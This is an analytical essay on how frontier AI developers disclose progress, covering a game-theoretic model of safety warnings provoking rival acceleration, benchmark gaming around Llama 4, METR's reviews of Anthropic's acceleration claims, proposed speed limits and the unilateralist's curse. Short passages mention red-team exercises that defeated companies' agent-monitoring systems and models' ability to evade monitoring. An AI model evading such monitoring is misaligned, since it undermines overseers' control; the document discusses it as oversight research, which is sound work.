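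Economists call this process unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the general argument that a receiver assumes the worst about whatever a sender conceals, so the sender gains nothing by concealing it. If this worked for AI, developers would report honestly without a treaty, as long as they had a trustworthy way to prove their claims.

Real sellers often keep quiet, however, and economists have studied why for decades. Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), treats this as one of three central questions. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) names two explanations from the 1980s. The receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence to disclose, so silence might not mean the sender is hiding something. Disclosure may also be costly.

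Suppose each company in the example loses 2 when it reveals its figure, because its rivals learn something useful. Companies 8, 9 and 10 still gain by revealing, and 7 and then 6 follow. The process stops there because company 5 would be worth 3 after the loss, which is also the average for the five silent companies. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost would leave some companies worse off after revealing than if everyone believed the worst of them.

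In this version, the weakest companies keep quiet. But a frontier developer probably loses the most by informing rivals when it has made an important advance, so the strongest companies may have the best reason to say nothing. A developer's audiences also interpret silence differently. An investor may suspect that the company has fallen behind, whereas a regulator may suspect that it is hiding something dangerous. A company can therefore find silence tolerable with one audience even if it harms the company with another.

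Kocourek notes that a firm can demonstrate a breakthrough without giving away the technology, as SpaceX does when it launches a rocket, but has no credible way to show that it has not made one. An agreement to limit AI would depend on this second kind of evidence. A developer can show inspectors what its best public model does, but has a much harder time showing that it has no better private model.

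### Safety warnings that reveal progress

In the November 2026 model introduced earlier, Ding considers a laboratory that has found hard evidence of a dangerous capability and has good reason to disclose it. If the laboratory publishes a warning, outsiders can protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A rival also sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or bring its next investment forward. The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress. However, advanced laboratories find dangerous capabilities more often, so the rival can infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced.

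The warning affects the rival in two ways. Confirmation of the hazard makes hurrying riskier, but the hint that the sender is ahead makes catching up more valuable. "Advanced" here means that the laboratory has reached a technical milestone and that the rival still has a chance of catching it. The model uses these symbols:

- q is the probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced.
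- u is the rival's break-even belief. It accelerates after a warning if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above u, and keeps its schedule if the chance is below u.
- b is the laboratory's reward for reporting, including both the benefit of preventing an accident and any outside reward.
- k is the cost of preparing the report. It varies at random, with every value from 0 to C equally likely.
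- K_H and K_L are the losses that an advanced and a less advanced laboratory suffer if the rival accelerates. K_H is larger, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.
- x is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

An advanced laboratory reports a dangerous finding when its cost k is below b − K_H·x, so it reports a share (b − K_H·x)/C of its dangerous findings. A less advanced laboratory reports a share (b − K_L·x)/C.

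Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1, C = 5 and b = 1. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 20 percent of their findings. A warning would then come from an advanced laboratory 60 percent of the time, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 by reporting and gain at most 1, so it would not report. Knowing this, the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

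The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at the point where the rival does not care which it does. The general formula is x = b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

Here b† is 4.6, so the rival accelerates after 1/4.6, or about 22 percent, of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 7 percent of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones report 16 percent. The same formulas give the results for a reward of 2:

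| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 22% | 43% |
| Findings that advanced laboratories report | 7% | 14% |
| Findings that less advanced laboratories report | 16% | 31% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and then acceleration | 2.3% | 9.1% |

Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings, which is presumably what a government offering it would want. It also doubles the chance that each warning leads the rival to accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common overall. The rival still believes there is a 0.4 probability that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory. If that probability rose, the rival would accelerate after every warning, and the advanced laboratories would stop issuing them. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and whether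 the laboratories issuing them had become more advanced would not see that the race had intensified.

These exact figures depend on Ding's simplifications. The model requires b to be less than C − K_H, which is 2 here, so the second column is at the edge of the permitted range. The belief stays constant only because there is one rival with one break-even point. If accelerating is worse for some rivals than for others, a larger reward raises the belief somewhat, though the number of warnings and the rate of acceleration still rise together.

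When b is no greater than K_L, as in the first column, the model also has an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Each laboratory stays quiet because it expects its rival to take any warning as a sign that the sender is advanced. Ding discounts this outcome because less advanced laboratories lose less from pursuit and so have more reason to warn. A rival that understood this would not take a warning as a sign of great progress.

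### When warnings make an accident less likely

Ding shows that a warning lowers the risk of an accident, even if it speeds up a rival, when preventing that accident is the sender's only reward. The laboratory uses resources to prepare the report and suffers if the rival catches up, so it will warn only if it expects the protective measures to remove more risk than the rival's haste adds. Its decision to warn is therefore evidence that the warning reduces risk overall.

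The argument assumes that both companies would suffer in the same accident. It also assumes that the sender correctly judges how much protection the warning will bring and how the rival will react. The argument fails if a warning protects the sender's own customers while the rival's haste endangers people whose losses the sender does not bear. It also fails if the sender gains something else from the warning, such as publicity or legal protection. It is hard to accept that a frontier developer gains nothing else, since a developer that warns about a powerful model also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful.

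When laboratories receive outside rewards for warnings, the effect on risk depends on how much the warnings protect the public and how much they speed up rivals. In the worked case, warnings reduce the risk if the protection they bring exceeds 22 percent of the danger added by one acceleration when b = 1, or 43 percent when b = 2. A modest reward can be useful because a laboratory that ignores other people's losses will warn too seldom. But beyond some point, each increase in the reward does more to speed up rivals than to protect the public.

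Ding's more promising remedy is to let laboratories report confidentially to defenders as well as in public. In a separate example with different numbers, the rival accelerates after 61 percent of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel that provides two-thirds as much protection as public reporting cuts this to 8 percent and makes the total reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Advanced laboratories can avoid provoking the rival by reporting privately, and they would all do so if it often accelerated after public warnings. The benefit depends entirely on the rival not finding out about the private reports.

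### Two episodes from 2026

Ding illustrates the problem with two events, neither of which tests the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Fair or not, his remark shows that a competitor can take a safety warning as an advertisement.

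A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its models for cybersecurity work. Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The programme had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access is different from developing capabilities faster. Anthropic had also published summaries of the model's test scores, so competitors had more than the warning from which to judge its progress.

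The second episode involved no safety warning, but the response is better documented. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The same day, it began trying a new internal model on all the problems that were still open. By 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once.

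The rumour was exaggerated. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI finished its own proof before it contacted them and learned that they had not solved Navier–Stokes. Neither of them had published anything, but an inaccurate report of their success had helped to set off an enormous effort by a competitor.

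It is less clear how much of the effort the rumour caused. OpenAI also cites a large recent improvement in its new model as a reason, so it might have tried the problems soon anyway. Buckmaster says in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing about the pair's work. Ding treats the episode as evidence that competitors respond to signs of progress. It supports that claim, but it does not show that a company would rush the training of a dangerous model for the same reason.

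The episode also shows how competition for credit can interfere with careful reporting. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their result on 15 August and were trying to make the barely readable machine-written proof clear enough for other mathematicians to follow. After learning what OpenAI had done, Buckmaster posted their work two minutes before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its own result the next day.

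### When announcing progress discourages rivals

Other models reach the opposite conclusion about how rivals react. In the patent race that Kocourek studied in 2021, a firm needs two breakthroughs to win, and each firm chooses how hard to work. When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it works less if it has made none itself, because its chances have fallen, and harder if it has already made one, because it now knows the race is close. If firms know each other's position and hardly discount the future, effort in the model falls by about 30 percent in the first case and rises by about 75 percent in the second.

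A firm that has just made a breakthrough therefore has to guess how far along its rival is. If research is hard, the rival has probably made no breakthrough and will not make one soon, so the firm announces its success at once. If research is easy, the firm keeps quiet, because the rival will soon catch up. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, each firm would like the other to reveal first. Once one does, the other keeps its own success secret permanently.

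Later work by Kocourek and Kováč (2026) describes when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study announcements from which a rival learns both that the goal is achievable and that the sender has a larger lead. According to Ding's summary, firms in their model disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger.

The difference from Ding's model comes mostly from his assumption that the rival can still catch up, so news of the sender's progress makes hurrying more valuable. He notes that if the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival. An announcement from a developer far ahead of the field might therefore calm a race, while one from a developer in a close group would intensify it. The leading American companies seem closer to the second situation, so under Ding's model they should be inclined to hide their most important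 advances, and those that boast may have less to protect.

These firms all decide whether to disclose their progress after they know what they have found. Their incentives change if they have to decide beforehand. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly exceeds a slower shared pace gains a lasting lead before its rival notices. If detection takes too long, neither firm can rely on the other to keep to the slower pace. Both can then benefit from committing in advance to reveal their internal progress before they deploy a system, even though each would be tempted to hide a breakthrough after making one.

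## How measures of AI progress mislead, and what outside checks have found

A developer that committed to revealing its progress would still have to decide how to measure it. Most public claims rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Claims about progress inside a company rest on less settled measures, such as how much code its AI systems write or how much faster its staff feel they work. Any of these numbers can be accurate and still mislead rivals about who is ahead or how fast the most advanced systems are improving.

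### Test scores

A company announcing a model decides which benchmarks to list, which competing models to show beside it, and how many attempts each model gets. Readers mostly see the tests on which the new model did well.

Test questions can also leak into training data, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and answers. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its developer may not know. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured the effect using about a thousand new problems written to match a popular set of school maths questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. If that pattern holds more widely, leakage inflates the scores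 of followers more than those of leaders and makes a race look closer than it is.

Companies can also try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The best-known example is Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. Meta entered a version on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's entry ranked second, with 1,417 points, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When the site tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

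Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance would typically have put the top variant's rating about two standard deviations above the average. If chance in the voting gave ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the top variant would look about 20 points better than it was.

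Frequent testing also gave large companies more data on what visitors ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30 percent. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on similar questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

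The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model. They added the public version, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for inspection, and updated their rules. But they disputed parts of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and rejected its call to publish the scores of unreleased variants, because outsiders could not test those models. They had a point, since companies normally try several versions of a product and sell the best. The site could still allow this and remove most of the luck by rating the released version only on new votes.

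Meta denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the denial, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

Outsiders found the discrepancy within days because they could download the model and try it, which is not possible with a model that a company keeps to itself.

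### What companies report about their own speed

Supporters of pacing mainly want to limit AI research acceleration, which is how much AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In 2026 the leading companies began publishing figures on it.

Anthropic wrote in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. In September it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development tasks, up from zero in February. *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building* (Waldvogel, 2026) explains that people only supervised these tasks and gave high-level direction, and that Anthropic said Claude never worked without human involvement.

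OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

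Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true if AI's help has mostly made up for research getting harder, or if a lot changed in a few weeks. They could also reflect a loose use of "self-improvement". An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from the statements alone.

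### A survey of sixteen employees

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has checked some of Anthropic's claims against internal evidence. Its first review of the company's case on automated research, published in May 2026, examined a February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

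METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

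The survey's introduction told employees that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage people to understate what the model could do.

Five employees at first gave answers above the lowest option. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent. The fifth never directly answered the question, but the company still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, it could not catch employees who had underrated the model.

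METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field of research.

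The episode matters mainly because a leading developer decided whether it was near a dangerous threshold by asking so few people such a coarse question. It does not look like deliberate deception. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up messages, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, and the company was expected to correct the miscounted answer.

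### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second investigation was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

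METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4.

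METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore draws on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

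Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most alarming finding, but the supporting analysis was also redacted.

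Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since a full account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same, but it is also a convenient one, because the information is commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The investigation also found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of the document, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

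Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company told prospective investors that it might cross it imminently.

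*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This fits the incentive to report a result just under a regulatory line, although Anthropic had set this line itself. But Anthropic also had an incentive to report a higher number, because it was about to sell shares to the public and many investors would have welcomed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

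The range of the estimates matters more than the dispute over 1.97 and 2. If equally reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, no inspector can say with confidence when a company passes a limit of 2.

### Why the measures give different speeds

The published figures for acceleration differ so much mainly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
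| Code shipped by Anthropic engineers | 8 times the earlier rate | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Anthropic employees' own estimates | About 12 times | Waiting for experiments and training runs |
| OpenAI agents' working time | 3.1 days per human day | How much each agent achieves in a day |
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Work that is hard to specify and grade |

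Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. A week's work now takes 56 percent of a week, so the engineer gets through about 1.8 times as much. If the mix of work stayed the same, the amount of code would also be about 1.8 times as large. An eightfold rise in code means something else has changed. Perhaps the engineer now writes programs that were not worth writing before, or AI uses more lines to do the same job.

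Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase in code is still some evidence of higher productivity. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his argument.

OpenAI itself warned that counts of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more compute. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of the cases.

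Staff surveys are a cheap way to measure how much AI speeds up work, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of developers were withholding some tasks from a similar trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed work on which AI probably helped most, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

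The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier Anthropic survey figure, recommended that outsiders run such surveys instead and also interview managers.

A twelvefold gain in personal speed could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In Cotra's explanation, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling total growth requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

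Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, then in a simple model

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Without extra compute, raising this rate two- to threefold requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

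This is close to the staff's 12, but the match is weak evidence. If labour had an exponent of a third instead of a half, the required increase would be 8 to 27 times, before any adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain. Her model is useful mainly for showing why a rival should not read "12 times" as a claim about how fast new models will arrive.

Capability indices come closer to what rivals care about, because they measure the models instead of the effort that went into them. But they depend on benchmarks where strong models are beginning to approach the top score, and they show little about work without a clear right answer. Changing the benchmarks or the models used to draw the trend can also change the measured speed of progress.

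### Two ideas of a speed limit

An agreement on pacing would have to choose one of these measures or find a better one. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed on 22 November a common standard based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate perplexity from pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A lower loss generally means a better model.

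Under one proposal, laboratories would agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not go past it until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit has an advantage over one based on benchmarks, which cannot show further progress once a model reaches the maximum score. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

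Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his main objection, that loss doesn't reflect what happens in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

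Kaplan also thought developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Even honest developers would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

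He wanted to track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to measure. METR's experience measuring the last one is not encouraging. And if Anthropic calculated the capability scores with its own private tests, competitors could not reproduce them.

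AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) noted that the companies also disagree about when to slow down. Pachocki's limit would hold models at a certain level until monitoring improved. Amodei's waiting period would let a developer train a more capable model but would delay its use in building the next one. A company could follow either rule while breaking the other.

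Technical work could settle some of this. For example, a neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every company's loss on it, which would make the numbers comparable. It would be harder to decide how much capability is too much while monitoring remains poor, because the answer depends on how dangerous each company thinks its models are.

### Lies, disagreements and hidden models

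Proven lies about AI progress are rarer than suspicious competitors might expect. Of these cases, Meta's Llama 4 entry comes closest to one, because readers could easily think the high rating belonged to the model they could download. Anthropic's August statement was literally compatible with its central estimate, but it left out the company's doubts and made the company seem slower than the private version did.

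Much of the remaining conflict looks like honest disagreement. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much AI was helping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an experienced AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If well-informed people with no product to sell can differ that much from METR's estimate, a rival's low figure is poor evidence of bad faith.

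Outsiders can misjudge AI progress when they don't know about unreleased models, even if no one makes a misleading statement. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, while including Anthropic's internal models makes a lasting acceleration much more plausible. The date each model became available to most employees was one of the most useful that METR obtained, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

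Penalties for false statements would not settle disagreements over how to measure AI progress. Neither penalties nor an agreed method would reveal an unreleased model to outsiders without access to the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei named METR as a suitable choice for the outside evaluators in his September plan, and Altman supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. If evaluators can see what a senior researcher sees, they should be able to notice an unreleased model or a convenient choice of benchmark.

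METR's *Updates* lists two early placements in which staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

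METR's access at Anthropic was unusually broad but narrower than an employee's. The evaluators neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was unfortunate because Anthropic asks others to devote more effort to safety.

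The evaluators' independence is also limited. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees from the companies it assesses, but it needs their permission to do this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. It is reassuring that METR disclosed all this, but a field with so few qualified people will produce many such conflicts.

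The terms of publication have improved somewhat. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review altogether, though it allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way and made no redactions. By November, METR could also disclose whether redactions had affected its main findings, and it did so prominently. Without that disclosure, readers might have taken the benchmark analysis for the whole case.

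The company still decided what to remove, and did so after seeing the evidence. An agreement could instead fix in advance which figures every evaluator will publish. Competitors would need only a few results that evaluators had measured in the same way at each company, not the training methods. A public body could read the full report and judge whether the redactions were justified. Mowshowitz goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

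Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that less certain. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that all three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

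Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company maintains that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to punish careless handling of its secrets, and sharing them with an evaluator can still be careless. But if experienced safety researchers can lose their jobs in a dispute over such contacts, other employees will probably tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI's account is correct. Companies that invite evaluators in could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell them and through which channels, and by promising not to dismiss anyone who follows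 those rules.

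## How one actor that doubts the danger can break a limit

Even if evaluators had full access to every frontier developer and all the reports were honest, the developers would still have to judge how dangerous the next model was, and well-informed people often disagree about that. If each developer keeps a limit only by its own choice, the least worried developer determines whether the limit holds.

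When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and this would have happened no matter how many other landowners had thought importing them was a bad idea.

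### The arithmetic of the curse

Let V be the true value of a step to everyone, negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each actor forms an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors average zero, so no actor leans towards optimism.

If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that all n actors hold back is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

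1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens 16 percent of the time. With five actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time. With twenty actors, at least one goes ahead 97 percent of the time, even though each is as careful as before.

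Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate rises further above the true value. When any member of a group can take a step alone, whether it happens depends on the highest estimate of its value.

To bring the risk back down to 16 percent, each of five actors could go ahead only if its estimate exceeded about 0.83. With twenty actors, the threshold would be about 1.4. This caution would rarely block a clearly good step. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five actors would still go ahead more than 98 percent of the time.

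Bostrom and his co-authors also calculated the best threshold for an actor that does not know whether a step is good or bad. If the values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

None of this shows that a particular limit on AI is wise. The 58 percent figure rests on the assumption that the step is harmful. If going past the limit would do good, a developer that broke it would benefit everyone.

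### How well the model fits AI developers

The model treats each actor's error as independent, but real actors share evidence. If half of the variance in each error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead falls from 58 to 41 percent for five actors, and from 97 to 65 percent for twenty. If all of the variance is shared, the actors all make the same error, and the chance is 16 percent however many there are. Frontier developers read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. But they also rely on private tests of unreleased models, which keeps their errors partly independent.

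Self-interest makes the problem worse. If the hope of profit adds 0.5 to every estimate, a single actor takes the harmful step 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats such a bias as a separate problem because it would mislead an actor even if no others existed. Frontier developers face both this bias and the added risk that comes from having several actors.

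*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) goes against a state's interest. A government that expected to lose control of such a system would have a selfish reason not to build it. But this restraint depends on each government's estimate of the danger, so the least worried government could still go ahead.

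Actors might also learn from each other's restraint. Suppose four actors would each have gone ahead on any positive estimate, and all four held back. With the same spread of possible values as before, a fifth actor that knew this should expect the step to do good only if its own estimate were at least about 3.3, which is very rare.

This assumption fits AI worst. A developer seldom knows which models its competitors decided not to build, or whether they held back out of caution or because they lacked chips. In a race, a rival's restraint also makes going ahead more tempting, because there is more to win.

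The number of actors may be small, which would lower the risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first superintelligence project would need so many resources that only states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. With two such states, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 29 percent. That chance rises if the step becomes cheap enough for others to take, or if each company in a country decides for itself.

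Developers also have to decide again with each new model whether to keep to a limit. If one actor makes five independent judgements, the chance that at least one is wrong is 58 percent, the same as when five actors each make one. Real judgements are less independent, because a developer that dismissed the danger last year will probably dismiss it this year too.

Finally, a step in the model has the same value whoever takes it. A developer that races because it distrusts its rivals does not accept this assumption, and better estimates of the danger would not remove its distrust.

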